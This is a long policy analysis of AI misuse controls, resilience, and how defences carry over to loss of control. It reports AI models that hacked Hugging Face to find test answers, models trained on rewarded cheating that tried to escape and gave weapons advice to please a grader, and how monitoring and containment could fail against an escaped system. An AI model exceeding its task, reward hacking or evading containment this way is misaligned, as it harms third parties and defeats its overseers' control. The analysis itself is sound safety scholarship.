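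The falling cost of matching GPT-3 fits the slower estimates. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

Meanwhile, the cost of training the newest models is rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, a developer that spent $100 million today would need about $4.3 billion to train a frontier model in three years. This is why Toner can oppose nonproliferation as a way to stop terrorists and still see a use for export controls. Export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they may limit how many countries or companies can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

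### Adaptation buffers

Most terrorists would wait for somebody to publish a model rather than train one, so the length of that wait matters most to defenders. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, which she accepts is a limited form of nonproliferation. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, with the help of uplift trials, so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

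Other researchers besides AISI have measured how far behind the best open-weight models are:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average of four months across general abilities since January 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
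- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured hacking ability alone in October.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's developer planned to publish the weights less than two weeks later. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts and was far behind the best American models on average, but someone with a free copy could keep trying.

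A buffer of three to seven months is short for the projects Toner has in mind. She wrote of a gap of "months or years" before equivalent open models appeared, and the recent measurements are all at the low end of that range. They are weak evidence about biology, though. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests, and nobody can tell from a general test score when an open-weight model will first be able to help with a particular weapon.

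### What would resilience involve?

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change AI systems or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm after a capability has spread. Climate policy has a similar division, between cutting emissions and building sea walls. They call the second kind adaptation and divide it by when it takes effect. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

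The table applies this division to two attacks. The measures against hacking come mostly from Bernardi and colleagues, and those against disease from Toner and from an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton.

| | Hackers attack a power grid | Terrorists release an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to catch and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders; tracking of dangerous materials |
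| Defence | AI tools that find and fix flaws; networks for sharing warnings | Stocks of protective equipment; broad vaccines and antivirals |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Disease monitoring; factories that can quickly make more vaccine |

Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and the measures against disease would help in a natural pandemic. Government spending on them would therefore be useful even if the warnings about chatbots prove wrong.

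Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as society's ability to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked. They recommend that companies release models in stages and that governments set up incident reporting systems, so that the people who have to respond find out in time.

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in spring 2026, make the most optimistic case. They point to fuzzers, tools that find flaws in software by feeding it random input. For years fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, and that 15-year-olds could knock large shopping sites offline. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies,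 and rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. In biology, they suggest that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the existing checks.

They also explain that governments haven't done more of this because resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government finds difficult. The president or a department alone can give an order to an AI company, and the company bears the cost.

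### The cost of strict controls

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that small controls will have to grow. To stop a capability from spreading at all, a government must restrict open-weight models, then perhaps license each release and limit where researchers can work. They consider a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the attacker, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, issued soon after they wrote, had all three features.

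However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it has little reason to get this wrong. The White House's testing framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so models that companies can still withdraw get more scrutiny than open models, which nobody can withdraw.

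Kapoor and Narayanan are unfair to call nonproliferation brittle for depending on a single chokepoint, since Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, weights and the use of models. However, most of these controls would fail together if someone published a sufficiently dangerous model.

Horowitz and Kahn propose working through standards instead. They have in mind bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel. Standards would suit a hospital buying a diagnostic tool or an army buying a drone, but they offer little protection from a terrorist with a downloaded model, who has no reason to follow them.

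### Is a short delay worth having?

Supporters of controls can reply that even imperfect ones gain time. An article in Lawfare makes this case for giving selected defenders early access to a powerful model, as Project Glasswing did, although everyone else then waits longer for the model's benefits. Toner would agree that delay is useful, since she favours keeping new models private for a while. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe export controls as a way to gain time, and say the question is how to use it.

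*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from February 2026, proposes a compromise in which developers release open-weight models in tiers, with more openness for models that have passed stricter safety checks, while governments invest in preparedness. But one capable developer who ignores the tiers is enough to end the delay they create, and the paper itself found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries.

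Barnett accepts that costs are falling fast but draws the opposite conclusion from Toner's. If nobody can contain a dangerous model once it exists, he argues, governments should keep the ability to stop anyone from training one. Under his plan, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. The dangers he has in mind range from terrorism to human extinction.

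But the ban would have the problem Toner identified. If the threshold started at 10²⁶ calculations and methods improved 10-fold a year, governments would have to lower it to 10²³ within three years to keep the same capability out of reach. Barnett recognizes this, so he would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. He concedes that control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to reach that capability. His argument for acting early is strongest for capabilities that still require enormous training runs, and it doesn't help with those that open-weight models already have.

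### Can society adapt in time?

The most serious objection to resilience is that building it takes longer than the buffer lasts. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will work. If AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive at once, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

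Hacking has provided the first real test. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, published in August 2026, concludes that repairs had still not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. In October, a series of critical flaws became public within days, which some called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert, who has long supported open models, thinks the strain may mean the system is working, because more people are now repairing the internet.

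Fixes can also help attackers before users are able to install them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned them into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. Even a user who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. Software makers could shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would cost far less than most measures on Toner's list.

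Preparing for pandemics takes longer still. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was exceptionally fast, but it took several months longer than the recent gaps between closed and open models. Researchers have been looking for a universal flu vaccine for decades. Checks on DNA orders should be quicker to introduce, but the American plan of July 2025 fell short of the compulsory checks that NTI had requested in 2023.

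These delays are an argument for controls only if someone uses the extra time. A software company with a list of flaws to fix can do a lot with three more months, while a health service with no plan would gain very little.

### Other comparisons

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds. Many of the 43 works she reviewed use nuclear history for purposes that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. That history provides a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, and it makes bold proposals seem less strange, since governments seriously discussed the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. It also provides warnings. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite extreme secrecy, so the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until the last moment and trust secrecy to keep rivals behind.

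Hatz is persuasive about scholarship, but she mostly selected work by scholars who set out to learn something from nuclear history, so it is not surprising that they did. She also counts a comparison as useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. By that standard almost any comparison is useful, and Horowitz and Kahn could accept her conclusion without changing their minds about policy.

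Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, spreads more like AI because it is software that anyone can copy. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the American government restricted the export of encryption, proposed built-in access for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the code for one method on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

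The history of encryption is good evidence that export controls struggle to contain software once ordinary computers can run it, but it is a poor guide to what happens if controls on AI fail. Encryption mainly protects people, so the public gained when the controls on it failed. An AI model that can write attacks or give advice on pathogens helps attackers as well as defenders.

Biological weapons are a better guide for AI policy than nuclear weapons. Dangerous microbes occur in nature and copy themselves, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers, so governments have no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran its huge programme in secret after joining. Governments therefore combine the ban with laboratory rules, export controls, disease monitoring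 and vaccines. Toner and Bernardi and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

The comparison with biological weapons fails because AI differs in the skill it requires and the incentives to develop it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy hampered Soviet bioweapons scientists, but a downloaded AI model works just as well in secret. States could also give up biological weapons without losing much they wanted, whereas companies and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from better AI.

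## Do defences against misuse also protect against loss of control?

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human ordering it. OpenAI had given several models very hard hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards, to learn what they could do and what protection they would need before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models got out of the test environment and broke into the company to look for answers to the test. OpenAI stopped the runs once it noticed, so it had not lost control completely, but it called the incident a "warning shot".

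OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has separate plans for malicious users and misaligned models. It relies on refusals, monitoring and access checks to stop malicious users, and says that refusals and monitoring can also limit a misaligned model. For misaligned models, it also asks whether the model can act alone, whether it has good values and follows instructions, whether anyone would catch it misbehaving, and whether it can reach anything it might damage. The Federation of American Scientists similarly advises policymakers to ask anyone proposing a policy whether the actor they have in mind is a human, a human working with AI, or the AI system itself.

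### Eight defences compared

The table applies that question to eight defences. It considers separately an AI system inside the company that built it and one that has copied itself elsewhere. The verdicts are inferences from how each defence works, since few of the defences have had a real test against a misaligned system.

| Defence | Malicious outsider | AI system inside its developer | Escaped AI system |
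|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Strong: a thief who can't get the weights can't run the model | Partial: limits on outgoing data slow a model that tries to copy itself, but it already runs on the company's machines | Weak: a copy is already outside |
| Customer checks | Partial: they exclude known offenders, but front companies may pass | None: the model is not a customer | Partial: a runaway model may need to prove an identity to rent chips |
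| Refusals and filters | Partial: they stop many requests, but some tricks get through | Partial: a filter can block an action whoever started it, but companies often relax filters for internal work | Weak: the copy leaves the company's filters behind |
| Capability tests | Useful: they warn what a user could do with the model | Useful but incomplete: ability doesn't reveal what a model will choose to do | Useful beforehand: they show whether it could survive outside |
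| Synthesis screening | Strong if every supplier takes part: an attacker needs the DNA | None against sabotage of AI research, which needs no DNA | Partial: suppliers check every order, but a person might order on the system's behalf |
| Infrastructure hardening | Strong: fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker | Strong only if it covers the developer's own computers | Strong: the system has fewer places to break into |
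| Incident reporting | Useful: other targets can look for the same attacker | Useful if staff notice: there may be no outside victim to complain | Useful: other companies can search their networks |
| Chip tracking | Partial: it makes secret training harder | Weak: the developer's chips are where they should be | Partial: it narrows the search, but hijacked chips may look normal |

Hardening works against the widest range of attackers. At Hugging Face, the models used some login details that anyone could have found on the internet, and removing them would have hindered a human thief too. But the models also exploited previously unknown flaws, so removing those details would not have been enough. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A hospital that lets an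 AI system repair its software may become safer from criminals while depending more on that system to work as intended.

Weight security overlaps with containment because both involve controlling what leaves a company's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company must now guard against its own models hacking their way out as well as against theft. The company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. But the overlap is only partial, because the model, unlike a thief, has to be allowed to run on the company's computers.

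In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. DNA screening could block the biological weapons, but Chin puts most of the effort much earlier, into halting development before a system becomes that capable. Screening would be a poor last defence against a system that could try many DNA suppliers or persuade people to help it.

Chip tracking would not have revealed anything at OpenAI, because the models ran on the company's own computing systems. It would be more useful if governments agreed to stop some kinds of training, because inspectors would then need to know where the chips were.

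Incident reporting only works if someone recognises the incident. One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of the models' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked its models to it four days later. If a model had sabotaged only OpenAI's own research, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

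### The case for overlap

An AI system acting against people would need many of the same abilities as a human attacker. It might have to break into computers, obtain money or materials, and carry out a long plan without help. A model that can do none of this is fairly safe, whether the danger comes from its user or from the model itself. The tests that governments designed with terrorists and hackers in mind would also show when a model can do all of it and therefore needs safeguards against both misuse and loss of control.

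OpenAI's framework partly follows this reasoning. If a model scores "High" for hacking, the company must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and safeguards against misalignment when using it widely inside the company. One reason is that a model that could hack past monitoring would undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. A "High" score for biology requires only the misuse safeguards, because it concerns a model's ability to help novices.

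But the overlap in biology grows as models act more independently. OpenAI's biological tests check whether a model can order materials over the internet, an ability that would matter with or without a terrorist giving instructions. Its "Critical" level for biology covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the whole process without human intervention.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives some evidence that a misuse test can prompt precautions against loss of control. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. In response, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including for work inside the company. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, though partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

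Such triggers are useful only if companies act on them. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) recounts an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking. Outside experts said in February that the rating required misalignment safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's framework mentions such independence when it describes the risk but not when it lists the safeguards, so either reading is possible. By July, OpenAI's models had worked on their own for days.

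Hacking tests also don't measure two of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control, a propensity to cause harm and an opportunity to do it. An AI system that writes a company's software may not need to be a good hacker, since it could slip a flaw into code it has permission to change. Anthropic describes this danger in a risk report. A poor hacking score is therefore decent evidence that a model couldn't break into a bank, but weaker evidence that it couldn't sabotage its own developer.

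In 2025, OpenAI treated a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown as a subject for more research. It set no threshold that would trigger safeguards because it considered the threat models too immature. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives loss of control its own risk tiers, alongside those for hacking, CBRN weapons and manipulation.

### Models used inside the companies that build them

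Access controls are designed for dangers that begin when an outsider gets hold of a model. A misaligned model could do harm months earlier, while its developer is testing it or using it for research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and may never release some of them. A company that can automate its researchers' work gains a lead over its competitors, and selling the system might help them catch up.

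Systems used inside a company can also be more dangerous than the public versions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal research system might also be able to change the company's code and start training a new model, neither of which a customer's chatbot can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts that, in the near term, serious sabotage by AI is most likely to be a concern within major AI companies. A misaligned system there could influence how its developer trains the next model, or tamper with the evidence that the next model is safe. To reduce this risk, the policy recommends limiting what internal systems can reach, reviewing the code they write, monitoring them, and gathering evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. To prevent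 people from using AI to develop weapons, it relies on filters, vetted access and protection of the model weights.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for programming and other work. Withholding the model keeps terrorists from using it, but doesn't protect Anthropic if the model escapes its control. The company also said that its most concrete tests could no longer measure gains in its models' abilities, so it has less warning of both misuse and loss of control.

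Even filters against misuse may not cover people working on a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access. Most were presumably doing ordinary work, but checks on customers would not have caught anyone misusing the model through these platforms.

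OpenAI already used much of the missing protection elsewhere. It monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

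The law has similar gaps. Kwon and Casper point out that the penalties in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill apply only when a company releases a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover internal use. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report incidents, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Neither law gives regulators an independent way to check what a company tells them. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

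Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in other dangerous industries and paid most attention to biological agents, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides. Rules for dangerous pathogens apply inside the laboratory, before there is a product to sell. This part of biological nonproliferation suits loss of control rather well. Applying it to AI would require companies to accept outside rules about which people and AI systems may use their unreleased models.

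### Refusing a request and having reliable aims

A model can refuse to help a terrorist and still do something its developer never wanted. Refusal training shapes how a model responds to certain requests, but a model pursuing its own goal has no outside request to refuse. During the Hugging Face incident, some models noted that the attack was probably outside their task and continued anyway, while others recognised the same problem and stopped.

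Safeguards on public products seem to help. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If a model would otherwise break in on one run in 20, a hundredfold reduction would cut the expected number of break-ins over 10,000 runs from 500 to five. Much of this protection is meant to keep models within their instructions rather than to stop terrorists, so the result is only indirect evidence about misuse filters.

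A defence against misuse can also fail because the model has bad aims. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating was rewarded. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy an automated grader. It had behaved less badly in the hacking simulations before this training. Work on making models' aims reliable may therefore also help keep them from assisting terrorists, but a filter that blocks questions about anthrax does very little to improve a model's aims.

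### When one goal gets in the way of the other

Hacking tests with the safeguards off can cause the kind of incident that safeguards against misaligned models are meant to prevent. Anthropic thinks a model is unusually likely to exceed its instructions in such tests, because they reward persistence and evaluators run them thousands of times. Impossible tasks may make this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the break-in.

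After incidents with its own models, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased systems. The pause reduced the chance of another escape but also stopped outsiders from checking what those systems could do. The tests resumed under stricter conditions, including live monitoring, no internet access by default, and confirmation that each task can be solved.

Secrecy creates a longer-lasting conflict. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself makes misuse harder, but it also excludes the users, researchers and journalists who, as Kwon and Casper note, often discover problems with public models. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from its public risk reports for safety or commercial reasons. As a partial remedy, the company intends to show independent reviewers a nearly complete version and let them publish their criticisms. The policy requires this review only once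 a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public report omits important information, unless the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one sooner.

Restricting access also gives more power to the few people who have it. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use its best systems to accumulate power without outsiders noticing, and eventually to threaten democratic government. They propose limiting access within the company, creating an oversight board, and sharing information with selected government agencies. Anthropic recommends that the industry's restrictions for the most capable systems apply even to chief executives, though it doesn't promise to follow all its recommendations if competitors don't.

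Restricted access can also leave defenders without help. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to counter the break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not add the company to its trusted access programme for defenders until later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A ban on open-weight models might have kept a similar tool from some attackers, but it could also have left Hugging Face without one during the break-in.

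## Did the focus on misuse make loss of control easier or harder to discuss?

Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress and state attorneys general were asking OpenAI about AI systems that had acted without orders. By then, security officials had spent about three years focused on the threat of terrorists and hackers using AI. That work may have prepared them to take a runaway system seriously, or it may have kept them from considering one until an incident forced them to. They might also have reacted the same way without any warnings about terrorists.

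| Hypothesis | What it claims | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | Misuse taught officials that AI could be dangerous, and they went on to loss of control | People and offices that began with misuse take up loss of control more readily than similar ones that didn't |
| Crowding out | Misuse used up the attention, staff and credibility that loss of control needed | As an office takes on misuse, it says and does less about loss of control |
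| Other causes | Better models, accidents, elections or donors drove interest in both | Loss of control gains ground after such events, even among people nobody had approached about misuse |

The focus on misuse could have made loss of control easier for some institutions to discuss and harder for others. For example, it might have led a think tank to study loss of control and a ministry to drop the subject from its agenda.

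### RAND's five problems

In January 2024 RAND published the first well-known trial of AI in planning a biological attack. Fourteen months later one of its vice presidents, Jim Mitre, was telling senators about AI that might resist being turned off. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, addressed the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide variety of mental tasks. He thought it might create five problems:

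- **Wonder weapons.** One country might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** The balance of power might change as armed forces adopt AGI, for example if hiding became easier than finding.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs how to develop dangerous weapons.
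- **Artificial entities.** AGI might become an independent actor, pursue aims its designers never intended and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself start a war, especially if one country misjudged how close another was.

Mitre gives one paragraph to amateurs with weapons and one to machines out of control, and doesn't call either problem more respectable or more urgent. This is what the open-door hypothesis predicts for an organisation that had started with biological attacks. But the other three problems concern rivalry between states, so a senator who came to hear about the military balance would have heard about loss of control without having to think about bioterrorism.

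RAND examined the rivalry further in a series of papers with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He moved from misuse to more general questions about advanced AI, though he came from AI policy research rather than defence.

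Even when both dangers are on the same list, policies against them can conflict. In a later talk, summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For instance, a government that hurries to build AGI before China does has less time to find out whether it can control its own system. In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre said officials should plan ahead for several contingencies, including a loss of control and a Chinese lead.

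### A cyberattack without an attacker

RAND also presented loss of control to officials as a hacking crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive, which were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

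The players therefore started with a problem that governments already plan for, and only later learned that no human was behind it. Smith and colleagues combined the two dangers because a rogue system would at first have to act through computer networks, much as a hacker does.

The players' discussions also suggest how a habit of looking for enemies could hinder the response to an attack. If China had carried out the attack, the players would have treated it as an act of war and prepared to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, the players would have wanted China to join a coalition against the terrorists. If a rogue AI had done it, they would have needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China would have been mobilising against a country whose help it needed. The players wanted faster ways to trace such attacks, and they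 looked for measures that would work no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in RAND's exercises, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. RAND designed the exercises to learn which plans and capabilities people would want in a crisis, not to measure whether anyone changed their mind. The exercises are decent evidence that officials can work on loss of control when it first looks like a cyberattack, but they can't show that the same officials would have dismissed it if it hadn't looked like one.

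RAND may have moved from misuse to loss of control partly because some of its donors cared about both and were willing to fund work on both. This complicates the view that the focus on misuse itself led to work on loss of control. Smith and colleagues list gifts from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, among others, and state that donors have no influence over findings. Some of these donors were interested in AI takeover before RAND ran its biological trial.

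### What narrower mandates can show

The main evidence that the focus on misuse crowded out loss of control is that most official lists of dangers dropped loss of control after 2024 but kept hacking and weapons. The priorities announced for Britain's AI Security Institute are one example.

Yet Peter Kyle, the minister who announced those priorities, also warned about loss of control at the same conference in Munich. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes him telling the audience that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". His institute also continued to study the problem. Kyle evidently took loss of control seriously even though he left it off his list of priorities, so such lists are better evidence of what governments wanted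 to advertise than of what they believed.

President Trump's order of June 2026 gives even less support to the idea that attention to misuse crowded out loss of control, because it left out biological and chemical weapons too. If crowding out were the reason, one would expect the order to cover the most feared form of misuse. It covered only hacking, probably because officials had just seen it demonstrated. A general reluctance to regulate would also explain why the order covered so few risks.

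Lobbying is another possible cause. In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, had about one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the count doesn't include what they discussed. But it means that concerns about loss of control had to compete for ministers' attention with the industry's case as well as with terrorism.

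### The "fig leaf"

A focus on misuse could also do damage by undermining credibility. When Toner questioned people who advocated nonproliferation for AI, she found that many were at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists. They also expected AI to advance so fast that controls would matter only briefly. They actually aimed only to delay the open release of new capabilities by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. Toner's own view is similar.

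Toner suspects that these advocates avoid their real argument in public because takeover and very rapid progress "both sound wacky", while stopping hackers and bioterrorists sounds respectable. Their audience therefore hears a case for permanent controls on who may have capable AI, justified by terrorism, and can reasonably object that such controls would be invasive and wouldn't work for long. She thinks people who use the threat of misuse as a "fig leaf" lose credibility that they would have kept by stating their actual concern.

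Presenting worries about loss of control as worries about terrorism could also lead officials to believe that measures against misuse solve the whole problem. Vaccines, software fixes and checks on DNA orders are sensible responses to terrorism, and Toner recommends measures of this kind against misuse. But she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people, because humanity has no experience of that.

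Toner bases this suspicion on conversations and gives no names or numbers. She exempts Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who seem to her to mean what they wrote about terrorists. Dario Amodei isn't a good example either, since he told senators that he feared both dangers. Many people sincerely worry about both. If some advocates did hide their fear of takeover, that suggests they expected a bad reception, but they could have been wrong.

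### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

ControlAI took the opposite approach and talked to British politicians about extinction from the start. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and nearly all the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

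The group asked each of them to support a short statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement repeats the warning by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", but doesn't mention terrorists or weapons.

Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten parliamentary supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had joined, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. More than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026, and lgonza and the co-author put the total at 125 in early May. They calculate that just under half of the politicians who had not already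 backed the campaign did so after a meeting. García Martínez had reported one in three a year earlier.

This is fairly good evidence that politicians don't need to hear about bioterrorism before they will discuss extinction. ControlAI drew respectability from the scientists' 2023 warning instead. Before García Martínez explained how a system might escape control, she would show a politician the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. She found that this worked better than making the claim on her own authority.

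The account comes from an advocate who wants the campaign to succeed. The outside assessment is hardly independent, since its writers disclose that they belong to a group some of ControlAI's staff founded. Politicians who accept a meeting may be more open to the subject than those who don't. Signing the statement also commits a person to less than making a personal prediction would, because the statement describes other people's fear of extinction.

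Above all, these were legislators rather than security analysts. An MP can support a statement and return to other business, while an analyst at a defence ministry has to say what the ministry should do. One parliamentarian asked a similar question, stopping García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what they could do about it. García Martínez has since brought up practical steps earlier in the conversation.

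The campaign also doesn't rule out that misuse played a part. Britain had held the Bletchley summit before the briefings began, so some of the politicians had probably already heard about AI and weapons. García Martínez partly credits two outside developments: the visible speed of AI progress, and the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians question whether existing law was adequate. Deepfakes are a form of misuse, though far less dangerous than weapons of mass destruction.

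When ControlAI's supporters turned to legislation, they used a cybersecurity bill. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to the bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It would also require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

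### The events of 2026

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, recall that a decade ago few people believed AGI would arrive in their lifetime, but policymakers and executives now think it could come soon. On this view, people changed their minds because of the models themselves. The incidents of summer 2026 gave officials a more specific reason to worry.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents that companies disclosed in July and August. Campaigners asked for a federal investigation, and a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI. A group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development might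 outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

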